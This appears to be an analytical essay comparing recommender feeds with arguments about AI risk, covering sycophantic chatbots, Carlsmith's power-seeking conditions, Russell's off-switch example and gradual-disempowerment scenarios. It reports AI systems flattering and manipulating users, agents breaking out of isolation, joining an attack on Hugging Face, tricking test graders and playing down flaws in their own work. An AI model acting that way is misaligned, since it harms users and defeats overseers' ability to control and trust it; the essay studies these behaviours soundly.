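Engineers have begun to build feeds with language models. The ranking code that X released in 2026 uses a neural network design adapted from Grok-1, xAI's language model. It is still a narrow system, because it predicts reactions to posts and can't hold a conversation. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment used a general language model to judge what each political post said. A feed like that can distinguish an insult from a kind reply, which a feed that only counts comments can't. It would also repeat the language model's mistakes, and if many platforms used the same model,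 they would share those mistakes.

Language models also write posts that feeds rank. After Facebook's 2018 formula change, people running political campaigns had to work out for themselves what the new formula rewarded. With El and Zou's method, a campaign could automate this by generating messages with a model, testing them on an audience and training the model on the ones that did best. The ranker would then pick the posts that get the most reactions from among posts the campaign had already optimized for reactions.

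Chatbot companies have some of the same reasons as social media companies to hold people's attention. OpenAI says it looks at usage patterns as well as ratings when it tests a new version on a small group of users. It doesn't say that it trains models to increase the time people spend using them. But if a version that keeps people talking looks better in these tests, selection could favor it anyway, as Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest.

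*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes online discussions in which many people called sycophancy a deliberate business decision to keep them engaged, and one compared it to the features of social networking sites. Others blamed the training method or people's own taste for validation. Users have no special knowledge of why a company trained its model as it did, so their comments are better evidence that they distrust AI companies than of the companies' motives.

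Some people have come to serious harm in long conversations with chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined records of such conversations and found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. One chatbot told a user that their idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP." When users brought up evidence against their beliefs, chatbots sometimes dismissed it. The researchers chose these conversations because something had gone wrong, so the figure doesn't show how chatbots usually behave or whether the flattery caused the delusions.

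*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which a chatbot chooses replies that support what the user already suspects, and the user treats those replies as impartial evidence. Even a user who reasons perfectly from that evidence can become confident of something false. Warning users that the chatbot may be sycophantic makes this much rarer but doesn't prevent it. The user quickly grows skeptical of extreme flattery, so a milder form may be harder to guard against.

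A feed can mislead people in a similar way by showing them only posts they agree with. But it has to choose from posts that other people wrote for their own reasons, while a chatbot can write an answer to the particular doubt someone has just typed.

### Where the comparison is now redundant

Direct evidence from chatbots now shows that training on people's reactions can produce a chatbot that flatters them, so there is no need to study feeds to find this out. The test with Love reactions changed the training and measured the result, Shapira and colleagues explained the mathematics, and GPT-4o flattered its users after its public release. Given this evidence, the audit of Twitter adds almost nothing about chatbots. This is close to what philosophers call screening off.

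Russell's third premise, which concerns learned manipulation, now has somewhat better support from language models than from the recommender systems he was writing about. Nobody has shown that a commercial feed learned to change its users because changed users click more. Williams and colleagues showed that language models can learn to manipulate users for better ratings, though only with simulated users.

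Feeds remain useful for questions about whole societies because they provide more evidence, though still incomplete, than chatbots or simulated audiences do. Nobody has followed chatbot users through ten years and several elections, and a simulated audience can't show how politicians and journalists would adapt.

The direct evidence also comes from small or outdated models. El and Zou trained models with only about 8 billion parameters, and Williams and colleagues used one of that size in most of their experiments. These were small even then, and GPT-4o is far behind the frontier models of late 2026. Developers could learn much more by training two versions of a current model, one with their users' ratings and one without, and comparing how each treats vulnerable people. OpenAI may have come close to doing this in 2025, since it says that each change in its April update had looked beneficial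 on its own, but the measures it used couldn't detect sycophancy.

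## What difference do agency and generality make?

People can stop a system from flattering users or promoting outrage once they decide to. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and a Facebook engineer could have turned off the feed's ranking in an afternoon. Russell's most serious warnings are about takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. Such systems would resist anyone who tried to stop them, and it isn't obvious that harms from a feed are any evidence about that.

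### Carlsmith's three conditions

Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses this comparison to explain why AI that seeks power worries him more than AI that merely malfunctions. Software that doesn't seek power can do a lot of harm, but only with the power it already has, and it won't resist when people step in. He focuses on systems with three properties:

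1. Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
2. Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
3. Strategic awareness: its model of the world is good enough to show what it would gain from having power. It could predict what would follow if it resisted being switched off, roughly as accurately as a person could, and would use the prediction in its plans.

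AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, plans ahead, but its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't meet the second condition unless it wrote the plan to achieve an objective of its own.

In the table below, the judgments on planning and awareness for AlphaGo and self-driving cars are Carlsmith's. The others apply his definitions.

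| System | Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed that ranks posts by the next reaction | In part | No | No |
| Facebook's notification system | No | Doubtful | No |
| AlphaGo | No | Yes | No |
| Self-driving car | No | Probably | Probably not |

The feed is rated "in part" on capability because it predicts the reactions of billions of people, which no human could do, and because persuasion is one of the listed tasks that bring power. But predicting what someone will click is not the same as persuading them, and other people wrote the posts. The notification system is harder to classify because it takes later rewards into account but has no model of the world to plan with. Carlsmith leaves open the similar case of AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft and follows long, flexible strategies without clearly representing where they lead.

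Carlsmith allows that a planner can consist of many parts that don't plan, so someone could reply that the feed is only one part of Facebook, which as a whole certainly plans and understands power. However, Carlsmith counts companies as human agents. That seems right here, because people did the planning when Facebook kept a formula that its own researchers had warned about.

### Why the coffee robot resists and a feed doesn't

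Russell's coffee-fetching robot shows why planning matters. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and a person will switch it off on the way with probability p. If the robot leaves that person alone, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it first presses a button that disables the person, its expected reward is 1. Pressing the button therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever p is above zero.

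This calculation would come out the same if the robot's task were delivering letters or proving theorems instead of getting coffee, because a machine can't finish most tasks while it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying on, acquiring resources and keeping their goals unchanged.

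Several people in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* tried to avoid the conclusion. Zador said that attacking people is dangerous for the robot because they may retaliate. If retaliation stops the robot with probability q, pressing the button is worth 1 − q, and the robot should press it only if q is less than p. LeCun wanted a safeguard in the objective. If the objective subtracts a penalty c for pressing the button, the robot should press it only if c is less than p. Since p can't be more than 1, a penalty of 1 is always enough, so LeCun was right that this behavior is easy to prevent.

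Preventing every behavior of this kind is much harder. Zador pointed out that a very powerful robot wouldn't need to hurt anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He meant this as reassurance, but a penalty on the button doesn't cover force fields. Russell answered that we are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

LeCun also argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to stay switched on. This is true of a single cup, but a system that manages a company's deliveries will always have another delivery to make. He also thought that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in drives, since orangutans, which don't live in groups, show no wish to dominate each other. But that may only be because orangutans have few long-term projects that domination would help.

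No recommender system has resisted being switched off. A recommender rewarded only for the user's next reaction has nothing to gain by resisting, because being off tomorrow doesn't reduce its reward. One trained for long-term engagement would lose reward, but it can only show or withhold items, which can't directly stop an engineer from switching it off, and it has no information about engineers. It could become harder to switch off indirectly, because a company is less willing to switch off a feed that people have grown attached to and A/B tests may favor such feeds, but in that case the resistance comes from the company.

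For the same reason, the fact that people can switch off recommender feeds shouldn't reassure us about more capable AI. People would be able to switch off feeds whether or not they could switch off more capable AI, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the fact isn't evidence either way.

### From LeCun's objection to the agents of 2026

LeCun's most serious objection in the 2019 debate was that "essentially no AI system today is autonomous." Engineers trained a system to optimize an objective, he said, and it then carried out its task without referring to the objective again, so it couldn't spontaneously depart from what it had learned. He added that programs that invented new strategies existed only in games and simple simulations, because they learned too inefficiently for the real world. LeCun was replying to Russell's argument that we don't need to know how future systems will work to see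 that a better optimizer of a fixed objective would be a problem.

LeCun's account was roughly accurate for 2019, and it fits feeds especially well. It doesn't refute Russell, who was talking about the future, but it does limit how much feeds can support his case. A feed can't serve as an early example of a dangerous agent because it isn't an agent in the relevant sense.

Four years later, evidence about agents was still thin. For *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) reviewed the published research, compiled a database of examples and interviewed six researchers who worked on the risk. She interviewed no skeptics, so the interviews probably lean toward concern. She found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective but not the intention, as in the standard example of the boat that went in circles for points.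 Some cases outside the laboratory were harmful. A healthcare screening system in use in 2019 predicted patients' costs as a proxy for how sick they were. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients, so the system rated them as healthier than white patients who had fewer chronic illnesses.

The evidence of power-seeking was much weaker. Mathematicians had proved that in certain simplified settings most objectives make it optimal to keep one's options open, but Hadshar knew of no public case of an AI system seeking power in the real world. Some language models generated text expressing a desire to avoid being shut down, but they may just have been imitating their training data. Perhaps the systems of the time didn't pursue goals consistently enough for the problem to appear.

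She also left open whether specification gaming would ever be extreme enough to threaten humanity. For that to happen, a faulty objective would have to look good enough for people to trust the system with something very important, and then lead it very far from what they wanted. Feeds meet the first condition, since companies gave them to billions of people, but not the second, because the measured damage is real but not extreme. Myanmar may be an exception, but the feed's share of the harm there is unknown.

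By 2026, researchers could study AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July, during a cybersecurity test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describes agents working together for days to trick the software that scored the test.

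This incident is direct evidence about agency, which no recommender could provide. The agents made plans, revised them over several days and left the environment OpenAI had put them in. They sought access to another company's computers because it would help them with a test, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. They seem to have wanted to find out how the test was scored, not to gain lasting control of anything, and the incident doesn't show whether they would have resisted being shut down.

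The Decoder reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, has documented dozens more such incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has described agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, for instance by playing down problems in their own work. It adds that this misbehavior is still "somewhat incoherent," so it should not be attributed to a single, steady goal.

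LeCun's statement about autonomy is therefore out of date. So is Hadshar's finding that there were no real-world cases of power-seeking, at least if the term is read broadly. Her question about how extreme the problem can get is still open. The recent incidents are worse than most of the examples she collected, because the systems are more capable and other people's computers were involved. But people noticed the incidents, and nobody permanently lost control of anything.

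### More understanding, more loopholes

Agency and generality are separate properties. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and plans with it, has agency but can only play games. A language model that answers one question and stops is general but has hardly any agency. Recommender feeds have neither property, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face had both.

Generality can make a system safer. In the 2019 debate, Rossi said that a robot able to kill should also have guidelines and priorities, so that it can understand that coffee isn't worth a life. Bengio hoped that machines could learn values instead of following a list of rules, because learned values might cover unforeseen situations. Both were describing research that had yet to be done. Today's frontier models do understand that coffee isn't worth a life, and they can explain why someone might want a working off switch.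 If a model acts on that understanding, its designers don't need a separate penalty for buttons, force fields and everything else.

A general system has more ways to go wrong than a narrow one. A ranker sorting 500 posts can only choose their order, so the only loopholes it can exploit are posts that get reactions for bad reasons. OpenAI's boat-racing agent could exploit only the rules of its game. An agent that can write programs and use the internet can look for loopholes in its task, in the software that grades it and in other companies' computers.

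Which effect wins depends on how fast each one grows. Suppose a narrow system can do ten kinds of things, and each has a 1% chance of containing a loophole that the system will exploit. The chance of at least one such loophole is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Now suppose a general system can do 500 kinds of things, but because it understands what people want, the chance for each is only 0.1%. The total chance is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%, so the general system is more dangerous despite understanding people much better. If its understanding cuts the chance to 0.01%, the total falls to about 5%, and it is safer than the narrow one. (These numbers are made up, and real loopholes wouldn't be independent.)

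Early experiments suggested that some problems get worse as systems become more capable. Hadshar cites a 2022 study in which more capable programs departed further from the intended goal when their objective was faulty, sometimes very suddenly. In another study, larger language models were more sycophantic and more often said they wanted to avoid being shut down. Both studies used systems that are now very old, and neither measured whether the models of 2026 act on what they understand.

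Developers don't have to combine generality with agency. Carlsmith noted in 2021 that many valuable tasks, such as translating text or classifying proteins, don't seem to need planning or any awareness of power, and that specialized software might handle most of the economy's work. But he expected companies to build systems that plan too, because planning is useful and may emerge as a by-product of training for other tasks. So far, that expectation has held up better than the possibility that specialized software would do most of the work.

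### Takeover needs agency

Carlsmith's argument for takeover has six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true.

1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build systems that meet all three conditions.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to use.
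4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that together do more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In 2021 he gave the first premise a probability of about 65% and all six together about 5%, which implies a probability of about 8% that the other five are all true if the first is. A year later he raised his estimate for all six to more than 10%.

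Feeds are evidence for some parts of this argument. They show that a system with a faulty objective can look very attractive to the company using it, which is half of the third premise. The other half is that it is hard to stop capable planners from seeking power. Feeds don't plan, so they have no bearing on that half, and they have no bearing on the fourth premise either. If someone raises their probability for the third premise from 40% to 50% after reading about Facebook, and changes nothing else, their overall estimate rises from 5% to 6.25%.

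Carlsmith worries less about software that doesn't seek power because people have time to notice the harm and correct it. The history of feeds also gives this reasoning a little support, since people noticed what feeds were doing and slowly corrected some of it.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

LeCun claimed in the 2019 debate that threats to humanity's existence have to be "explicitly designed as such." Russell answered with climate change, which many people consider at least close to such a threat. Nobody designed it, but oil and coal companies pursuing profit saw the warming coming decades ago and ran a successful campaign to keep selling fuel. This example involves plenty of agency, but all of it belongs to the companies, since fuel has no goals.

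Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI could cause a similarly gradual catastrophe. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh also co-wrote the simulation in which a recommender polarized its users.

1. Many different AI systems each do limited damage.
2. The damage spreads through the connections between economies, governments and armies, and different kinds of damage make each other worse.
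3. Society becomes less able to repair itself.
4. A shock that it could once have survived causes a collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Personalized propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and insecure household devices have given hackers a way into critical systems. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments can't restore order because hardly anyone trusts what they are told, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

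Recommender systems belong in the first step of this argument. Kasirzadeh imagines AI assistants built into them that keep manipulating people while adapting to how they respond. The feeds of the 2010s did something far weaker, but evidence that they spread hostility and misinformation is evidence that one of the smaller harms is real. No AI system in the example plans the collapse, but the example does include networks of hijacked devices with some agency. The scenario therefore requires some agency, though less than a takeover does.

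The crux is how quickly people repair the damage. Imagine that AI adds 4 points of damage to society every year, that society collapses at 100 points, and that people repair a fixed share r of the existing damage each year. The damage then approaches a ceiling:

ceiling = 4 / r

Suppose the harms are the same size in two cases, but people repair the damage at different rates. If they repair 20% of it a year, the damage levels off below 20 points and the collapse never comes. If they repair only 2% a year, the damage heads toward 200 points and passes 100, the point of collapse, in the thirty-fifth year. A long list of harms therefore can't show that a catastrophe is coming unless we also know something about the rate of repair.

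In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes the related criticism that gradual scenarios like Kasirzadeh's include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out feedback that slows the damage. This is a little unfair, since she allows for local recoveries and says that the capacity for self-correction shrinks as damage builds up. But she assumes this decline without showing that it will happen.

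She replies to two other objections. The first is that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is an awkward example because the world recovered from it. The second objection is that nobody can track or predict so many interacting harms. She sees this complexity as an advantage because it makes the model more realistic and shows governments what to monitor. But it also makes the hypothesis hard to test, since almost any bad news about AI could count as another step toward collapse.

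Recommender feeds are most useful here as evidence about how harms get corrected. Facebook took years to act on its researchers' findings, and the states took years more to get a settlement. This correction was slow but much better than none, and the harms were never large enough to damage the courts and legislatures that had to deal with them.

### Getting what we measure

The scenario closest to the story of recommender systems comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*. In his example, someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would be good for society can't do it by trial and error, because no quick measurement will show whether they have succeeded. The first part of the scenario has five steps in the summary by Clarke, in *Clarifying "What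 failure looks like"*:

1. Goals that are easy to measure are easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure.
2. Machine learning makes this gap wider.
3. People therefore put AI systems to work all over society on measurable proxies for what they want.
4. They give these systems more and more influence, until the systems may be making all the decisions in some areas.
5. The proxies come apart from what people care about, but by then people can no longer take their influence back.

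For instance, a police force that relies on such systems might reduce complaints by suppressing them and make people feel safe by hiding its failures. None of the first four steps requires a machine that plans to seize power.

Feeds have already gone through the first three steps in one industry. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* describes the scenario as being about special-purpose AI, although it doubts that the scenario is likely enough to worry about. Christiano also expects a period in which people recognize the problems, improve the proxies and add restrictions. Facebook's successive changes to its ranking formula fit this description well. He thinks this period will end when the systems become too complex for people to correct without relying on more AI, which will have measurable goals of its own.

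Most of the dispute is over the last step. Clarke points out that AI doesn't directly kill everyone in this part of the scenario, so it threatens humanity's future only if people get stuck in it. They might get stuck because competitors would fall behind if they stopped, because powerful companies block reform, because people honestly disagree about whether things are going badly, because they have forgotten how to manage without AI, or because the AI resists. One critic answered that the first four are ordinary political problems, which make reform slow but not impossible, and that the fifth requires AI that seeks power. As an example of reform, the critic cited YouTube, which at first had its recommender maximize clicks but has since changed it.

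Christiano's later remarks partly support the critic. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, he imagined a world that has handed its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People couldn't reverse this, he said, because they would have no other way to get the work done and because the AI could clearly stop them. The second reason depends on agency. A commenter on the original essay similarly complained that readers took it for a story without robot armies, even though by the end every effective army would consist of machines.

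The second part of Christiano's essay depends on agency throughout, so the record of recommender systems is not evidence for or against it. A system that seeks influence has reason to perform well in training, because people give more influence to systems that perform well. Training might therefore produce many such systems, and people might not notice until a war or disaster gives the systems a chance to stop cooperating.

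### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, try to do without power-seeking altogether. They think people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system ever conspires against them, and even if each system does what its designers intended. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve human interests, but nothing guarantees that they will.
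2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because these systems need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
3. As AI takes over those roles, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards something that is bad for people, AI will pursue the reward more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads from one system to another, as when rich companies influence the laws that apply to them.
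6. Eventually people can't command resources or affect what happens, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

A government that relies on taxes from AI companies would have much less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them than one that relies on taxes from wages. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many systems rather than a single agent.

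Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe a society that slides toward disaster without any serious opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A rumor that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of being replaced by AI could set off strikes, new political parties and bans long before AI replaces most people. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity." He argues only that steady decline isn't the only possible future, not that the upheaval would end well.

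Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process, and answer that each means of resistance weakens along with the others. Voters might use the state to protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers will spend some of that profit on influencing the state and public opinion. Countries and firms that hold back will lose ground to those that don't. The American states' case against Meta partly supports both sides, since the states won real concessions but the strictest limits depend on Meta's competitors accepting them too.

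Recommender systems are most relevant to the fourth claim. Kulveit and colleagues cite A/B testing and recommendation algorithms as technologies that have already made content more addictive, and they expect AI to find and exploit people's weaknesses more efficiently. The parties that rewrote their posts to suit Facebook's formula are a modest example of the fifth claim, since a change in one company's product altered how politicians behaved.

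Feeds are poor evidence about the second and third claims, which make this argument different from the others. Facebook's feed has always depended on people to write most of the posts and to scroll through them, and advertisers paid to reach those people because they had wages to spend. Clickbait annoyed users, and Facebook had a reason to cut back on it because it needed them. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about what happens when that need disappears, and no recommender system has yet operated without it.

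## How have advocates and critics used the comparison in public debate?

The comparison reached a wider public in 2023 through "The AI Dilemma," a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against addictive design. They described social media as humanity's first contact with AI, and chatbots and image generators as the second. They argued that although the software that chose which posts people saw was simple, companies' use of it to compete for attention caused addiction, polarization and a weaker democracy. They expected companies to compete just as hard with the newer systems, this time for intimacy with their users.

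Most of Harris and Raskin's talk concerned dangers other than takeover, such as scams, faked voices and products released before they are safe. They draw a lesson about institutions from social media: a new technology gives power to whoever uses it, which starts a race that ends badly if nobody coordinates it. This lesson would hold even if no feed ever learned to change its users, so the weak evidence for that part of Russell's argument doesn't undermine it. But it does require that competition made companies behave worse. Meta's settlement with the states gives some sign of this, since the strictest terms depend on what Meta's rivals do. However, the harms researchers have measured are much smaller than the ones Harris and Raskin describe.

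Shortform's *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* summarizes a 2026 podcast interview in which Harris applied the comparison to the AI race between the United States and China. He said the United States developed social media first and turned it into a tool of mass manipulation that harmed its own society. This is a fair warning that being first doesn't protect a country, but it gives little reason to prefer being second, since Myanmar built none of these platforms and fared far worse with Facebook than the United States did.

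### Legislators who think they acted too late

American legislators often describe the history of social media as their own failure. In May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a subcommittee hearing with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, by saying that Congress had failed on social media and had to do better with AI. Russell testified before the same subcommittee two months later.

Senator Chris Coons made much the same case on CNN in September 2026, according to Raw Story's *'Cannot afford to miss this moment'* (2026). *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes the alarm in Washington that week. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had written that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees agreed, and dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Coons said the heads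 of the leading AI companies seemed "scared by their own inventions." He himself warned of more ordinary harms, including higher utility bills, strained water supplies and lost jobs.

The history supports these senators' claim about Congress, which did leave most of the work on social media to the states and the courts. It gives less guidance on what Congress should have done. Researchers still disagree about which harms came from ranking, so a Congress acting in 2012 would have had to guess, and might have passed a law against filter bubbles while ignoring infinite scroll. The safest early law would probably have required companies to share data with outside researchers, because the data would have been useful whichever harm turned out to be real.

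### Feeds as a place to practice

Around 2019, Vendrov and Nixon made a more hopeful argument to effective altruists, who look for the causes where their effort will do the most good. They argued that work on making feeds serve users' values would be good practice for aligning general AI. In both cases, engineers have to learn from imperfect feedback what people want, get the software to explain its choices, and stop outsiders from manipulating it. Feeds may be an unusually hard test of defenses against manipulation, because intelligence agencies and marketers attack them constantly, with far more resources than any company's internal testers. Feeds also have so many users that researchers would soon find out which ideas work.

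Vendrov and Nixon guessed that solving the problem for recommender systems would solve 1–10% of it for general AI, though they could imagine the true figure being 0.1% or 90%. They then estimated that this would reduce the risk from AI by 0.01–0.1%. They seem to have calculated this by taking 1–10% of the 1% reduction that another organization expected from doubling the field's budget. That step is hard to follow, because solving a tenth of the problem should reduce the risk by much more than 0.1%. Vendrov wrote that he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything.

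Their essay also blamed feeds for damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization. In October 2021, after a reader objected, they added a note conceding that the evidence for such harms was "quite weak and speculative," but said that their main argument didn't depend much on it. They were right, because their claim is about technology, and a feed can be a good place to practice whether or not it has hurt anyone.

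They worried more about what would happen if the practice went well. People who had come to trust well-behaved feeds might hand more decisions to AI, and methods that worked on feeds might fail on more capable systems.

The case for practicing on feeds is much weaker now, because researchers can practice on general models that huge numbers of people use every day. Feeds might still be better for learning how to measure software's effects on people over several years.

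### When a weak example discredits a sound argument

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, takes the risk from superintelligent AI seriously. His 2020 review of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* was mostly admiring, but the way the book persuades readers made him nervous. Russell discusses problems that people already fear from the news, such as faked videos, job losses and radicalizing feeds, and argues that future AI will go wrong in the same way. Readers find that they already believe AI is dangerous, and superintelligence no longer sounds strange to them.

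Alexander complained that research had not borne out several of these fears. For instance, one study had found that social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism. He thought careful readers would notice that Russell accepts most of the objections, but that others would not. The evidence on feeds now supports Russell slightly more, because Gauthier and colleagues have since found that X's ranked feed shifted some users to the right.

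Alexander imagined people in 2040 asking why they should believe scientists about superintelligence when the same scientists had once panicked about faked videos. He wasn't sure this would happen, since the people who had been wrong about weapons in Iraq didn't seem to have lost status. He also considered the objection that people who expect superintelligent robots to destroy humanity are in no position to call anyone else's fears exaggerated. He answered that an extreme claim about the distant future can be easier to defend than a modest claim about the present that the evidence has ruled out.

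Logically, an argument should be as strong after one of its examples is discredited as it would have been without that example. Russell's coffee robot would still have a reason to disable the person who might switch it off, even if no feed had ever radicalized anyone. But most listeners can't check an argument about superintelligence themselves, so they have to judge the person making it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks a speaker who warns about AI is equally likely to be careful or careless. Careful speakers use an exaggerated example 20% of the time, and careless ones 60%. Warnings from careful speakers are right 40% of the time, and those from careless ones 10%. The listener at first gives the warning a 25% chance of being right, the average of 40% and 10%. The listener then learns that the speaker's example was exaggerated. The odds that the speaker is careful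 fall to 20 to 60, or a 25% chance, and the chance that the warning is right falls to 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 10% = 17.5%, even though the listener has learned nothing new about AI.

One of Alexander's readers, Zack M. Davis, gave a reason for accuracy besides reputation. If advocates report the evidence that actually convinced them, listeners can combine it with everything else they know. By this standard, someone who came to fear AI through arguments about off switches shouldn't open with the example of Facebook. Russell may have met the standard, because, as Alexander allowed, his book may retrace how he reached his views.

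Opening with the extreme claim also puts people off. An anonymous senior House Democrat told Solender that people who present such predictions usually undermine their own credibility, and said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong."

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Russell treats present harms as evidence about future ones, but some of his opponents think the two compete for attention. In June 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, while Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. In both her opening and closing statements, Mitchell suggested that even talking about the possibility was a dangerous distraction from immediate problems such as misinformation and bias.

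Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in a commentary on the debate that by this reasoning everything distracts from everything else, so climate change would distract from obesity. He also thought Mitchell was assuming the answer to the question under debate. Byrnes believes that AI has more than a 10% chance of causing human extinction within fifty years. If he is right, the danger deserves attention even if other serious problems get somewhat less. If the chance is negligible, that is reason enough to ignore it, whether or not it distracts from other problems.

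Byrnes also argued that the present and future problems are partly connected, using social media as his example. He said that large trained models are very hard to inspect, which makes both recommendation algorithms and out-of-control AI harder to deal with. This reply is less convincing than the others because Facebook's engineers could inspect their ranking software fairly well. They mainly lacked a way to measure its effects on people.

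Byrnes is right about the logic, but whether one worry crowds out another depends on how people behave. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) evaluates the distraction argument by considering whether each supposed effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. For example, critics say that such talk increases hype about AI and investment in it. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry.

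The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject. Participants then rated several possible effects of AI.

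The table shows how reading about existential threats changed people's views of AI's immediate harms, compared with the control group. If the reading had distracted people from these harms, the numbers would be negative.

| Question about immediate harms | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause them? (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely are they within ten years? (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
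| How significant would they be? (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six figures is negative. It was close to statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, but it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. The increase of 0.18 was clearly significant, but its replication was not after the same correction. Reading about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Participants in every group still thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

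This is good evidence that worry about catastrophe doesn't displace ordinary readers' other worries, at least right after they have read the news. It reveals little about editors, regulators or funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI make well-documented harms less visible. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) points to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, has directed to AI safety research. That figure shows that worry about future AI attracts substantial funding, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to research on feeds or bias.

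*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) rejects the choice between addressing AI's present harms and its future risks, arguing that present harms may worsen other threats to humanity's existence. Kasirzadeh later made a similar argument about accumulating damage. Someone who accepts this has a reason to fix feeds even if they care only about catastrophe. But the paper leaves estimates of how likely these effects are to later research.

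### Social media and "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan, who has written one of the clearest accounts of how feeds work, draws a different lesson from them than Russell does. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and that people should treat it as a tool they can control rather than as something like a separate species. They expect its effects on society to take decades, and think that, if they are right, drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm.

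*AI as Normal Technology* uses social media as evidence about institutions. According to Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary, the essay argues that market incentives can favor safety in aviation because it is clear who caused a harm and who must pay for it. Social media is its example of what happens without that clarity. After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause and the airline may have to pay, but if a country's politics turns nastier, nobody can say how much of the change Facebook should pay for.

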